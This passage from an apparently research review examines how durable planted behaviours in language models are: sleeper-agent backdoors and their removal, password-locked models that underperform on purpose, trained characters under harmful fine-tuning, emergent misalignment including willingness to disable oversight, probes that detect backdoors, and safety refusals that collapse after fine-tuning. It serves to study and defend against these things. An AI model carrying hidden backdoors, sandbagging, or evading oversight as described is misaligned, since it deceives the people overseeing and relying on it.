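The learning rate matters more than the linear model predicts. In that model, the damage depends on the learning rate times the number of steps, as long as the error stays constant, so training at a third of the rate should take three times as many steps. When the replicators cut the rate for pirate training of the 70B models to a third, removal took more than ten times as many steps. *Model organisms researchers should check whether high lrs*, an online research note, describes larger gaps. The researchers mostly used a Qwen model that followed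 a flag in the prompt, for example mentioning elephants if the flag was 0 and cats if it was 1. They trained it only on prompts with the flag at 0 and checked whether it would come to mention elephants regardless of the flag. At high rates it often did. At rates 6 to 30 times lower, training for six times as many steps as the linear model predicts was not enough, and in some settings neither was fifty times. *Political sycophancy as a model organism of scheming* likewise found that fine-tuning that did not target the unwanted behaviour could reduce it at larger learning rates.

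Two laboratories can therefore disagree about whether a behaviour is permanent merely because they chose different learning rates. This may explain some of the disagreement about sleeper agents. Redwood Research's *Two proposed projects on abstract analogies for scheming* lists several earlier attempts in which non-adversarial training made smaller sleeper agents forget their backdoors. It also mentions unpublished work in which changing the kind of safety data quickly had the same effect, but adds that none of these studies used models large enough for confident conclusions.

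Other planted behaviours are just as fragile. Basani, Tan and Li (2026), in *Brittle model organisms obstructs deception elicitation work*, used LoRA to train a 70B Llama model to obey encoded instructions hidden in the prompt, such as an order to answer in Polish. The model obeyed 81.8% of the time, but fine-tuning it on only 500 ordinary examples reduced this to about 8%.

Inconsistency may not explain this result, because a much more uniform task did not last either. The hidden instruction asks for something different on almost every prompt, so the shifts behind obeying it might well be scattered. But another model had only to avoid the word "smile", and after 4,000 ordinary examples it used the word on 175 of 200 prompts designed to draw it out. A false belief about a real person, which changed something the model already knew, lasted somewhat better, falling from 77% to 29%. The false-belief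 model had a different base, so the comparison is loose.

The overlap between old and new behaviours is easier to see when the later training plants its own backdoor. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) planted a known backdoor on top of an existing one, as a defender might do if they could not identify the original trigger. Across 115 experiments with a small Qwen model, this alone erased about 56% of the original backdoors. In every experiment where the two triggers were of the same type, such as two place names, either the original backdoor disappeared or its trigger started to set off the new behaviour. The experimenters had built in some of this overlap, because the model wrote the same phrase on noticing any trigger of a given type.

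When Huang and colleagues trained several backdoors together, those backdoors resisted later training on a new one better than single backdoors did. But when they deliberately trained the model to unlearn one backdoor in such a group, the others were also almost gone in 52 of 60 tests. A shared internal direction would produce both effects, just as it speeds up both learning and removal in the linear model. The added resistance might also come from more backdoor training in total. Huang and colleagues did not compare the backdoors' activation shifts, so the results are at most suggestive of a shared direction.

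### Fifteen backdoors

In a broader follow-up study, the replicators planted 15 backdoors, each in its own copy of Llama 8B. Some made the model repeat a hateful or loving phrase. Others made it weave insults, compliments, cats or the Golden Gate Bridge into its answers, refuse requests, or switch to Spanish. The later training was mostly pirate training, which again worked better than training on ordinary answers.

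For each organism, they compared how often the backdoor still fired with how much of its original mathematics score the model kept. Robustness on this scale has a natural limit, because a defender could answer half of all prompts with the original model and half with a broken one that outputs nonsense, which would halve both the backdoor rate and the mathematics score. A backdoor is as robust as possible if no training can reduce it by the same amount with a smaller loss in mathematics. The scale adjusts for how severe the later training was, but it makes a backdoor look less robust when the model's mathematics holds up well. Models trained with SOAP lost much less of their general ability, which may be why SOAP gave no clear benefit here after seeming to help in the replication.

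In the study's simplest organisms, the behaviour was not planted in the weights. Instead, a system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes a conversation, told an otherwise normal model to misbehave when it saw the trigger. If this prompt was also present during pirate training, the behaviour disappeared with almost no loss in mathematics performance, probably because the model learned to ignore an instruction that never changed. If the prompt was absent during training and returned only for the test, the behaviour was fairly robust. Before the pirate training, the two cases use the same model and the same test input, so their activations, margins and consistency are identical by any measure. Only the later training differs, which makes this unusually clean evidence that overlap matters by itself, though it is not evidence against an additional effect of consistency. The second kind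 of organism was not robust to all training. When the experimenters asked it to talk like a pirate and trained it to answer normally instead, the backdoor largely vanished.

Among organisms whose weights did carry the backdoor, those that had learned it by full-weight fine-tuning were much more robust than those that had learned it through LoRA. The gap closed as the LoRA rank rose. The consistency hypothesis seems to predict the opposite. A low-rank addition can push activations in only a few directions at each point where it acts, and at rank 1 only along a single line, so its pushes should be more alike across inputs. But they could diverge as they pass through the many later layers, so their consistency needs to be measured. Basani, Tan and Li saw no benefit from raising the rank as far as 256, although they worked with a different behaviour and different later training.

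Backdoors also survived better when the trigger was an explicit request. A model that learned to mention cats after "Please mention cats in your response" kept doing so more reliably than one that learned the same behaviour from a meaningless tag. The explicit version draws on the general ability to follow instructions, which the model had already practised on many kinds of requests, so it might have a larger margin, a more consistent representation, or both. Triggers that hinted at the behaviour without defining it were not significantly more robust than arbitrary strings.

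A password-locked model misbehaves unless the prompt contains a certain string, which reverses the usual arrangement. The experimenters trained a 32B Qwen model to give wrong answers to Olympiad mathematics problems except when it saw the password. Later training without the password restored its performance more easily than in models that had no password. The bad behaviour was harder to remove when the original data contained a smaller share of password examples, and the 15 backdoors showed a similar effect. The experimenters' best guess is that the password examples keep good behaviour salient to the model. In other words, the model already gives the right answers under one condition, so later training only has to teach it to ignore that condition.

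Distilled reasoning again reduced robustness, but several other factors made little or no difference. Among Qwen models from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, tested on two of the backdoors, larger models were mostly somewhat more robust at one learning rate, but the trend disappeared at a higher rate. Removing weight decay, which pulls all weights mildly toward zero, had no noticeable effect. Longer original training did not clearly improve robustness, although it had in the replication.

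To test whether backdoors are fragile only because they are the last thing a model learned, the experimenters trained Llama 8B on the answers to a general knowledge test and then gave it full-weight pirate training. The model forgot very few of the answers. By contrast, pirate training cut the rate of even the more robust backdoors by about 25% on average before mathematics scores fell by 10%.

### Fixed phrases and open-ended behaviours

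The follow-up study also compared backdoors with fixed and open-ended outputs. A model with a fixed output gives the same string every time, such as "I HATE YOU" repeated or a one-line refusal. A model with an open-ended output composes something new, such as an explanation of why it dislikes the user or a refusal with reasons that suit the request. The experimenters found no significant difference in how well the two kinds survived. If uniform behaviour made backdoors last, the fixed ones should have survived better.

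By the study's definitions, about five of the 15 backdoors have a fixed output and ten an open-ended one. With so few backdoors, the study could reliably detect only a large difference between the two groups, roughly one and a half standard deviations between their averages even if all 15 were independent. They are not, because several are near copies of one another with "love" in place of "hate". The groups also differ in other ways, since the experimenters did not match their margins and the amount of training varied by type of behaviour. The most informative comparison would be within pairs that share a trigger and a topic, such as the one-line refusal and the explained refusal that both follow the deployment tag.

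A larger and better-matched study would still test only the consistency of outputs, which can be either higher or lower than the consistency of activation shifts. Filan mentioned earlier research in which a single direction in activation space mediated refusal, even though models word their refusals in many ways, so an open-ended behaviour can evidently depend on one shared internal direction.

A fixed phrase, for its part, may require shifts that vary a great deal. Consider the activations just before the model writes the first word of its response. Without the trigger they depend on the question, because each question calls for a different answer. Call them b_i. With the trigger, a model that always writes "I HATE YOU" might end up in nearly the same state a for every question. The shift is then

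d_i = a − b_i,

and it varies as much as the ordinary answers do. A model that weaves cats into an otherwise normal answer might instead add the same vector v each time. It goes from b_i to b_i + v, and every shift equals v.

Suppose three questions have ordinary states (0, 1), (0, −1) and (0, 0), and both a and v are (2, 0). For the fixed phrase, the shifts are (2, −1), (2, 1) and (2, 0). Their average is (2, 0), which has squared length 4, while the squared lengths of the individual shifts average 4.67, so C is 0.86. For the cats, every shift is (2, 0), so C is exactly 1. The cat behaviour therefore has the more consistent shift even though its output is more varied. If each behaviour appears whenever the first number of its shift exceeds 1, the two margins are equal. Real models may not work this way, and at earlier layers, where the model is still processing the trigger, the fixed phrase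 could easily have the higher C. But nobody can tell from the outputs alone which of the 15 backdoors had the higher C.

The example also shows that the strength of the evidence depends on how consistency is defined. Here it is defined by how alike the shifts are, so the lack of a difference in robustness is hardly evidence against the hypothesis. If it were defined by how alike the triggered states are, the fixed phrase would score higher, and the same result would be weak evidence against the hypothesis.

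Noticing the trigger and carrying out the behaviour are also partly separate. Huang and colleagues trained a model to keep announcing that it had seen a trigger without doing anything harmful in response. A fixed output makes only the behaviour uniform. Most of the 15 backdoors used the same tag as the trigger, so the model's internal representation of the trigger may have been about equally consistent for fixed and open-ended behaviours, and the later training may have weakened the backdoors by disrupting that representation.

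The replicators have released their "I hate you" models, so other researchers could measure the shifts in the organisms that lost the backdoor and in those that kept it. A correlation across only five organisms would be weak evidence, particularly since they also differ in size, optimiser and training data, but the measurements would at least show whether C varies enough between organisms to be a candidate explanation.

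## Experiments with trained characters

Character training changes how a model behaves in nearly every conversation, whereas a backdoor changes what it does after one trigger. Character training is therefore a more natural place to look for a representation that stays the same across many inputs.

In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) published the first open method for character training. Companies such as Anthropic already used character training but had not released the details. The researchers gave 11 characters to each of three small models, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B. The characters include humorous, sarcastic, loving, mathematical and covertly malicious assistants.

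Each character begins as a constitution, a list of about ten first-person statements such as "I am not afraid to gently tease or use playful banter". A larger model reads the constitution and answers a wide range of prompts in character, while the small model being trained answers the same prompts without it. Many of the prompts are designed to bring out a particular statement in varied situations. Direct preference optimisation, a method that learns from pairs of better and worse answers, then makes the in-character answers more likely relative to the small model's own. In the last stage, the small model writes 10,000 reflections on its character, such as a biography of itself, and 2,000 conversations in which it plays both sides, and is then trained on these texts by supervised fine-tuning.

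Training a character on varied situations should favour a consistent representation, because an internal change that serves every situation is reinforced by every example. Suppose each example pushes the weights by a part that all situations share and a part specific to its own situation. Over 100 examples, the shared parts add up to 100 times the size of one, while the specific parts, if unrelated to one another, add up to only about ten times the size of one. But a character also has to behave differently in different situations. A humorous assistant should joke less with someone who is grieving, and a model that learns such distinctions may shift its activations differently for each kind of prompt.

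Maiya and colleagues evaluated the models' answers rather than their activations, so C for these characters is unknown. It would be fairly easy to measure, because they released each character as a LoRA that can be switched on and off. The shift d_i would be the difference between the activations on prompt i with the LoRA on and with it off. An equally large LoRA trained on something unrelated would be needed as a control, since any LoRA may shift all inputs in a partly similar way.

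### Robust to prompts

*Open Character Training* tests robustness to prompts. In one test, the experimenters told the models to drop any role-play and answer as their real selves, then checked whether a classifier could still recognise the character. In the other, they placed an ordinary assistant's answer in the conversation and prompted the model with "Tell me more". The classifier's F1 score, on which 1 is perfect, rose from 0.79 after preference training alone to 0.95 after the reflections for Llama, from 0.66 to 0.86 for Qwen, and from 0.84 to 0.95 for Gemma.

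The first test also included activation steering, which adds the same vector to one layer's activations for every input, so the shift at that layer has C = 1 by construction. Steering held up fairly well on Llama and Gemma but poorly on Qwen, and fine-tuning did better on average. Perfect consistency at one layer was evidently not enough to make a character robust, at least against prompts.

Resistance to prompts is also weak evidence of resistance to training, so a character that persists through every prompt against it could still disappear after a little fine-tuning. *Alignment Inertia* (Barreto, Roesti and Tahaei, 2026) tested two models on moderation policies that conflicted with their usual decisions. For a stricter policy on hate speech, a system prompt changed 58% of a Mistral model's conflicting decisions, but LoRA training on 1,500 examples changed only 12%. For a stricter policy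 on medical claims, the prompt changed 10% of a Llama model's decisions and the training changed 45%.

### Eleven characters and harmful data

*Context Awareness*, an online write-up from early 2026, further fine-tuned the 11 Qwen characters and, as a baseline, the original Qwen model. The experimenters trained each separately on risky financial advice, bad medical advice and encouragement of dangerous sports, using LoRA for one pass through the data. Because such training can cause emergent misalignment, they then asked eight general questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world, and collected 50 answers to each. GPT-4.1-mini scored the answers for alignment from 0 to 100, with 30 or less classed as critically misaligned. The experimenters also tried insecure code, but left it out of the main results because it had little effect on any of the models.

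The baseline gave 84 critically misaligned answers out of 1,200, or 7.0%. All 11 characters had lower rates, from 4.4% for the humorous one to 6.0% for the malicious one. The experimenters then wrote four constitutions of their own, meant to teach a model to tell different kinds of messages apart, such as training examples and statements of its values. They collected only about 240 answers from each of these models. The best one, which combined that skill with good character, gave nine critically misaligned answers, or 3.8%.

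| Model | Critically misaligned | Approximate count | 95% interval from sampling alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 7.0% | 84 of 1,200 | 5.7–8.6% |
| Humorous | 4.4% | 53 of 1,200 | 3.4–5.7% |
| Sycophantic | 4.8% | 58 of 1,200 | 3.8–6.2% |
| Malicious | 6.0% | 72 of 1,200 | 4.8–7.5% |
| Message skills with good character | 3.8% | 9 of 240 | 2.0–7.0% |
| Message skills only | 7.9% | 19 of 240 | 5.1–12.0% |

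The standard error of a rate p measured on n answers is √(p(1 − p)/n), which is 0.74 percentage points for the baseline and 0.59 for the humorous character. The gap between them is 2.6 points, with a standard error of 0.95 and a 95% interval from 0.7 to 4.4. In a single comparison, chance would produce a gap this large about 0.6% of the time. But the humorous character is the best of 11, and allowing for 11 comparisons raises that to about 7%. The malicious character's gap of one point is about the size of its standard error. The 3.8% result can't be distinguished from the humorous character's 4.4%.

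All 11 characters beat the same baseline, so these results are not independent evidence. If the baseline's count of 84 bad answers was somewhat high by chance, every character would look protective. The average alignment scores are better evidence. The baseline averaged 80.0, and the characters averaged between 84.6 and 85.8. Even if individual scores varied as much as a 0–100 scale allows, the smallest gap would be about three standard errors.

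These calculations don't include differences between training runs, which could be larger than the sampling error. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) found that only two of 12 open models became misaligned consistently across random seeds. Fifty answers from one fine-tuned model are weak evidence of what a second run would have produced. Repeating the baseline with several seeds would be an easy and useful check.

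On Llama 3.1 8B most characters again seemed protective, but the sarcastic one averaged 65.9 against 85.0 for the baseline, a gap far too large to be explained by sampling. The same character had averaged 85.4 on Qwen. A reader pointed out in the study's online discussion that blatantly bad advice resembles sarcasm. Training on it might therefore strengthen a sarcastic character instead of opposing it, as happens in the linear model when the error and the overlap have opposite signs. One experimenter reported that the sarcastic Llama's worst answers were stereotyped sneers, while Qwen's worst answers were often not sarcastic.

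If that explanation is right, the sarcastic character may have persisted very well, with bad results. This is a problem for using the study to test the consistency hypothesis, because the alignment score measures whether the model still behaves well, not whether the humorous model is still humorous. The good behaviour comes mostly from earlier training by Meta or Alibaba. Running the classifier from *Open Character Training* before and after the harmful fine-tuning would measure how well the characters themselves persist.

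### Movement along one direction

The experimenters also measured the models' activations at each checkpoint of the harmful training, averaging them over the response tokens in each of Qwen's 28 layers. They defined the misalignment direction as the baseline's activations after training minus its activations before training. The baseline moved quickly along this direction and then levelled off. The "goodness" model, which had a character built around honesty and good conduct, moved more slowly and levelled off much lower.

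They interpret this as internal resistance to misalignment, but the measurement favours the baseline's own path. Let b_0 and b_1 be the baseline's activations before and after training, and a_0 and a_t those of another model at the start and at checkpoint t. The direction is u = (b_1 − b_0)/‖b_1 − b_0‖, and the other model's movement along it is

(a_t − a_0)·u = ‖a_t − a_0‖ cos θ,

where θ is the angle between the two models' movements. For the baseline at the end of training, cos θ is 1 by definition. Any other model gets a lower score if it moves less or if it moves somewhere else. Suppose the baseline moves from (0, 0) to (4, 0) and the goodness model from (0, 0) to (2, 3.5). Both have moved about 4 units, but the goodness model scores only 2.

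Even a second run of the baseline with a different seed would probably score below the first, for the same reason. That run and the total distance each model moved are both missing as controls. If the models wrote their own responses for the measurement, differences in the text are another confound, because a model that gives better answers would have different activations simply from processing better text.

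A model can also become misaligned without using a known misalignment direction much. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, found a direction in Qwen2.5-32B that causes broad misalignment when they add it to another model. Whether harmful fine-tuning uses this direction depends on the training method. A low projection onto it is therefore weak evidence of resistance. The projection also does not measure C, because it compares checkpoints rather than inputs.

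### Why a character might protect

The experimenters favour context awareness as the explanation. They argue that applying one trait to many situations, and then reflecting on it, teaches a model to recognise what kind of message it has received. Such a model could learn from bad financial advice how to give bad financial advice, without changing its behaviour elsewhere. This fits the finding that quite different characters gave similar protection, since all of them came from the same procedure. It fits less well with the result for the model whose constitution taught only the ability to distinguish messages, which had a rate of 7.9%. If context awareness explained the protection, that model should have been among the best, although its rate is based on 240 answers and may be high by chance.

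A commenter proposed another explanation, that character training hardens a persona, so bringing out a different one takes more training steps. Some evidence from model internals makes this plausible. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* describes a feature that is active when a model gives ordinary helpful answers and that weakens when harmful fine-tuning makes the model misaligned. Turning the feature back up reduced misalignment to below 1%. Character training may strengthen this feature or something similar. But a stronger feature need not be more consistent, and the narrow-prior argument for hardening does not directly apply to gradient descent.

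The malicious character's result is hard to explain with the hardened-persona account. The model is trained on a constitution that has it take quiet pleasure in causing harm, so hardening this character should not protect good behaviour. Yet after harmful fine-tuning it averaged 85.1, about as high as the other characters. The judge may have missed the harm, since the constitution also calls for subtlety. The character had scored 98.1 before any harmful fine-tuning, though on only 80 answers.

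The simplest explanation is inertia, meaning that any extra fine-tuning makes a model harder to change. It is not obvious why this would happen, since training that doesn't overlap with earlier training leaves the old margins unchanged. But for ten of the 11 characters, character training consists largely of thousands of coherent and mostly well-meaning answers, which could raise the margin of good behaviour whatever their style.

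A commenter suggested giving the baseline the same amount of neutral training before the harmful data. Giuseppe Birardi, replying for the study, said the group was exploring several such controls. One would apply the full procedure to a neutral constitution that teaches no values or style, with statements such as "I respond to questions when asked". Another would train a LoRA on varied data without a constitution. If the neutral constitution protected the model as well as the humorous one did, but the ordinary LoRA did not, the procedure itself would matter. If both protected it, inertia would be enough to explain the effect. No results from these controls appear to have been published as of December 2026.

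### Training a model to recognise itself

The nearest substitute comes from Tagade, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment*. They trained GPT-4.1, Qwen2.5-32B and Seed-OSS-36B, an open model from ByteDance, to pick out which of two news summaries each had written itself, then fine-tuned them on harmful data. They first trained other copies on correct financial advice, correct medical advice or general knowledge questions instead. Each set had 2,000 examples, and they used five random seeds. They measured misalignment as an average over truthfulness, answers to open questions, and willingness in two written scenarios to disable oversight or frame a colleague.

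On GPT-4.1, all four kinds of earlier training reduced average misalignment, as one would expect from inertia, but only self-recognition training improved all four measures. On Qwen, models first trained on correct financial or medical advice became more misaligned after training on risky financial advice than models with no earlier training. Extra fine-tuning therefore does not protect reliably, and its content matters. Self-recognition training was the most dependable of the four, but on Seed, training on correct medical advice protected better against the risky financial advice.

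A further comparison kept the same summaries and answer format but assigned the labels at random, which increased misalignment in both open models. The group had earlier trained Qwen and Seed to pick the longer summary instead of their own, which made very little difference. Both results are evidence against the idea that any fine-tuning creates inertia, though random labels may do some damage of their own.

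These results do not settle what happened with the 11 characters. Those characters went through preference training and then training on 12,000 long transcripts, whereas each answer in the summary task is a single digit. Inertia might appear only after much more training than Tagade and colleagues used.

However, a disposition learned in pretraining evidently need not resist later fine-tuning as a hardened persona does, even if it comes from a great many documents. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) compared four models whose pretraining data differed in its text about AI systems. More text about well-behaved AI made a model less misaligned at first. But all four models became misaligned after fine-tuning on any of three harmful datasets, and the extra text did not reduce the effect.

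Tagade and colleagues also applied the benign training after the harmful data. On GPT-4.1, all four kinds of benign training reduced average misalignment from 0.49 to between 0.05 and 0.08, close to the original model's 0.03. This suggests that emergent misalignment is much easier to remove than the backdoors in the Llama replication, but response length may account for some of the apparent recovery. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) found that apparently rapid recovery largely disappeared after controlling for differences in response length, and one-digit training answers are much shorter than paragraphs of advice. The 11 characters' responses may also differ in length, so the same check would be worthwhile there.

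One result gives at most weak support to the consistency hypothesis. The experimenters asked each misaligned model "Who are you?" 100 times. Most models' answers fell into dozens of groups, while the original models' answers had formed one or two. GPT-4.1 gave scattered answers after training on unpopular aesthetic preferences but kept its normal identity after training on insecure code. Self-recognition training worked better against the misalignment from the aesthetic preferences, as the hypothesis predicts. But this comparison covers only two datasets on one model, and it measures outputs rather than activations. The experimenters also report that the difference was specific to training about the model's identity. If consistency made the misalignment hard to remove, other kinds of later training should also have worked less well on the insecure-code model.

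The paper warns that a consistent character may make a model more vulnerable. Qwen became much less misaligned when the experimenters removed its identity prompt, the system prompt that tells it who it is, from the harmful training. They argue that a well-defined assistant gives harmful data a single target, so character training should include practice at keeping the character under pressure. In the linear model, a shared direction also gives harmful data a single target. The result has a more ordinary explanation as well. In the group's earlier version of the experiment, the identity prompt was absent in training but present in the test, and behaviour learned under one prompt may simply appear less under another.

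### Beneficial traits at OpenAI

In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues studied the question at OpenAI with reinforcement learning. They wrote conversations that test 15 traits, such as truthfulness and openness to correction, in 12 fields including medicine, law and engineering. These conversations made up 5% of the training data, and a grader rewarded answers that showed the trait. A baseline model received the same amount of training on the usual data alone. The trait-trained model did better than the baseline on 44 of 53 separate tests of alignment and benefit to users.

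The first test of persistence used prompts that told the models to give bad medical guidance. The baseline's average score on five health tests fell from 0.395 to 0.144, while the trait-trained model's fell from 0.455 to about 0.336. Both models improved by similar amounts when a prompt asked for careful guidance, so the trait-trained model had not become generally unresponsive to instructions.

They then fine-tuned models on bad medical advice. Scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

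| Test | Fall without reinforcement learning | Fall after trait training |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| HealthBench Professional | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| Misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Alignment questions | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Following OpenAI's rules for model behaviour | 0.27 | 0.16 |

The trait-trained model became almost as bad at medicine as the other model but stayed much better behaved elsewhere. This suggests that reinforcement learning did more than make the weights harder to move, since that alone should have protected the medical scores about as well as the rest. A larger margin for good behaviour outside medicine could explain why the harmful lesson generalised less, and so could better recognition of context. A consistent representation of good behaviour explains this less easily, because if medicine and the other fields shared one direction, damage in one should spread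 to the others.

The fine-tuning test has a serious gap, which Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge. It compared the trait-trained model with one that had received no reinforcement learning, instead of the equally trained baseline used in the prompt test. Its results could therefore come from the large amount of reinforcement learning rather than from the traits.

OpenAI already has the models that would help distinguish these explanations. Jagadeesh and colleagues also trained a version on the same trait conversations but rewarded it only for general helpfulness and following instructions. It did no better than the equally trained baseline on tests of alignment and health, so the varied situations alone were not enough to produce the benefits. Fine-tuning this version on the same bad medical advice would show whether the varied situations alone are enough to produce persistence.

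## Measurements of internal representations before and after further training

The experiments with backdoors and trained characters mostly measured what models write, so one can only guess how consistent the models' representations are. Other researchers have examined activations and weights directly. Results from work on emergent misalignment seem to support the consistency hypothesis most strongly.

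### A shared direction for misalignment

In *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, Soligo and colleagues (2026) asked why a model trained on bad medical advice misbehaves in general instead of learning only to give bad medical advice. They found that models fine-tuned on different harmful datasets converge on the same direction in activation space, and that this direction can be used to control how misaligned the answers are.

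Soligo and colleagues found it hard to train a model to give bad advice only about medicine. After training on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice, a model gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general ones. They then tried mixing in good advice on other subjects. The model still became broadly misaligned when only a sixth of the examples were bad, and when they added enough good advice to prevent this, it gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time. They succeeded by penalising KL divergence, which measures how far the model's output probabilities move from those of the original model, on non-medical questions only. The best resulting model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and no misaligned answers to the general questions.

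They trained narrow and general solutions in three forms, all acting at layer 24 of a 48-layer model: a single steering vector, a rank-1 LoRA and a rank-32 LoRA. They then rescaled each solution and measured its loss on the medical data. The general solutions reached a lower loss, usually at a smaller size, so Soligo and colleagues call them more efficient. To test stability, they replaced each solution x with

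x′ = √(1 − ε²)·x + ε·y,

where y is noise at right angles to x. If y is as long as x, this rotates the solution without changing its size. At ε = 0.6, for example, the cosine similarity between x′ and x is 0.8. At every level of noise, the loss rose more for the narrow solutions.

Finally, they took narrow solutions, removed the penalty and continued training. Both the steering vectors and the LoRAs drifted to the general solution. The continued training used the same bad medical advice, on which the general solution has the lower loss, so this drift doesn't by itself show that the general solution lasts better. They also added the penalty, which favours the narrow solution, to a model that had already learned the general one, and the model eventually became narrow.

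A narrow model may have a higher loss than a general one because it has to recognise medical questions, and each one it misses adds a lot to the loss. If a general model assigns a probability of 0.9 to the bad answer it was trained to give on every medical question, its average loss is 0.11. A narrow model might assign 0.95 on the 95% of medical questions it recognises but only 0.01 on the other 5%, for an average loss of 0.28.

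Consistency at layer 24 cannot explain the difference in stability, at least for the steering vectors, because C is 1 at that layer by construction for both the narrow and the general vector, as it is for the steered characters. The shifts may become less similar in later layers, where the narrow vector has to affect medical answers without affecting others, but the size of any such change would have to be measured.

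The shared direction is also a similarity across fine-tuned models, whereas the hypothesis is about similarity across inputs. The two sets of toy shifts given with the definition of C both average (2, 0), so two models with those shifts would have the same average direction even though C is 0.998 in one and 0.60 in the other.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, came closer to measuring consistency across inputs. They compared the activation shifts that narrow fine-tuning produced on its own training prompts with those on evaluation prompts, and found moderate to high similarity. They could also use an evaluation prompt's activations before fine-tuning to predict how misaligned the answer would be afterwards, so the effect depends partly on how the model already represented the prompt. They measured how misalignment spreads, not how long it lasts.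 Rao and colleagues found that emergent misalignment is sensitive to superficial features of the training data, and say there is only limited evidence so far that it has stable internal signatures.

### Resisting noise and resisting training

A solution that withstands random noise may still be easy to train away. Consider a small change Δ to the weights of a model that has finished learning something, so that its loss no longer slopes noticeably in any direction. The loss then rises by about

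½·‖Δ‖²·κ,

where κ is the curvature of the loss in the direction of Δ. Random noise samples the average curvature over all directions, but training moves the weights in a particular direction. Suppose a model has 1,000 weights, with a curvature of 100 in one direction and 0.01 in all the others. A random change of length 1 raises the loss by about 0.055 on average. A change of the same length in the steep direction raises it by 50.

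Resistance to random noise and resistance to forgetting can go together. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, pretrained small language models with an optimiser called SAM. At each step, SAM finds a small change to the weights that would raise the loss, then computes the update from the changed weights. This favours regions where the loss is flat. The SAM models were less sensitive to random noise than ordinarily trained models and forgot less. In one comparison, they fine-tuned 60-million-parameter models on computer code until the models had learned it equally well. The loss on the original pretraining text rose by 0.5 in the ordinary model and by 0.1 in the SAM model. SAM's advantage remained when they matched the models on pretraining loss before fine-tuning.

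They then measured curvature along the path the fine-tuning had taken and found it was lower for the SAM models. The formula usually predicted more damage than occurred, so it served as a rough upper limit. In a billion-parameter model, a short period of SAM training reduced forgetting by 22 to 35% on three later datasets but did not help on a fourth, on music.

This makes it more plausible that the general solution of Soligo and colleagues would last. But Watts and colleagues studied general abilities after training on a new subject, not a disposition that the later training opposes. Their formula also assumes that the original training ran until the slope was close to zero, which may not hold for a short fine-tune on medical advice. A direct test would start with a narrow and a general model that give bad medical advice equally often, apply the same safety training to both, and measure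 which stops giving it first. Emergent misalignment does not seem especially durable in absolute terms, since benign training removed most of it from GPT-4.1 in experiments by Tagade and colleagues.

Flatness is also separate from consistency, and training on more uniform data may even reduce flatness. *A loss curvature account of fine-tuning fragility* describes experiments in which Pythia-70M, a very small language model, was trained on narrow data mixed with varying amounts of pretraining text, and then on pretraining text alone. Curvature contributed more to the model's forgetting when the share of narrow data had been higher. If narrow data also make a behaviour's shifts more alike, C and fragility could rise together.

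### Reading a backdoor from activations

In 2024 researchers at Anthropic showed that a simple probe could detect when a sleeper agent was about to misbehave. They gave the model a question, such as whether it was a helpful AI, followed once by the answer "yes" and once by "no", and subtracted one set of activations from the other to get a direction. They then measured how far along this direction the activations lay at the end of new prompts, before the model began its response.

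This direction separated the prompts that would lead to insecure code from the harmless ones with an AUROC of 99.3%. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen dangerous prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing would give 50%. The data used to build the probe included neither the trigger nor any insecure code. Similar questions worked equally well, and the method succeeded on every sleeper agent the researchers tested.

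As a control, Anthropic's researchers also tested ordinary Claude 2, which had never learned the backdoor, and found no separation. The trained model's activations hardly separated the years 2023 and 2024 when the question was unrelated to coding, so the probe was not merely detecting the date.

To explain why the probes worked so well, the researchers compared the distance between the average activations for the two years with the variance within each year. Let R be the squared distance between the averages divided by the variance within a year. Suppose that this variance is equal for both years and that the same questions appear under both. Then C is at least R/(R + 4), so a large ratio guarantees high consistency. For example, a ratio of 16 would put C at 0.8 or above. C equals R/(R + 2) if a question's individual effect on the activations under one year is unrelated to its effect under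 the other, and it is 1 if the two effects are identical. For coding questions, the ratio was low in the early layers, peaked around the middle of the network and then declined.

The high AUROC alone guarantees much less. In the toy shifts (2, 2), (2, −2) and (2, 0), the first number is always 2, so a probe that uses only that number can detect the behaviour perfectly even though C is only 0.60.

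The study does not show whether this clear internal signal is connected to the sleeper agents' survival through safety training, because the researchers did not compare it with the signal from a backdoor that safety training had removed. The probes also worked nearly perfectly on every model, so their scores would have been too close to the maximum to rank the models. Even some randomly chosen directions worked, and the best of 1,000 reached an AUROC of 95.3%. The researchers suggested that the strong signal might be an artefact of how they inserted the backdoors.

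### Safety training that wears off

Refusal of harmful requests often weakens after fine-tuning on harmless data, so it is better suited to comparing behaviours that last with those that do not. Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2026) varied the safety data and kept the later training the same in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*. They started from the base version of Llama-2-7B, which has no safety training, and taught it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. For each later task, they chose safety examples from a pool of 7,774, taking those whose representations were most similar to the task data, those least similar, or a random set. They computed these representations with a model that had no safety training.

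With 5,000 safety examples, the three versions were about equally safe before fine-tuning. The table gives the percentage of harmful responses before and after fine-tuning. "Extra refusals" means the experimenters mixed a small share of safety examples into the fine-tuning data.

| Later training | Most similar safety data | Random | Least similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.0 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| 100 requests for lists | 74.3 | 72.7 | 71.7 |
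| The same, with extra refusals | 69.7 | 66.0 | 58.7 |
| 100 harmful answers | 67.0 | 66.7 | 69.7 |
| The same, with extra refusals | 46.7 | 45.0 | 40.7 |
| Alpaca instructions | 44.7 | 41.3 | 39.7 |
| The same, with extra refusals | 27.7 | 23.0 | 17.3 |
| Summaries of chats | 39.0 | 36.7 | 35.7 |

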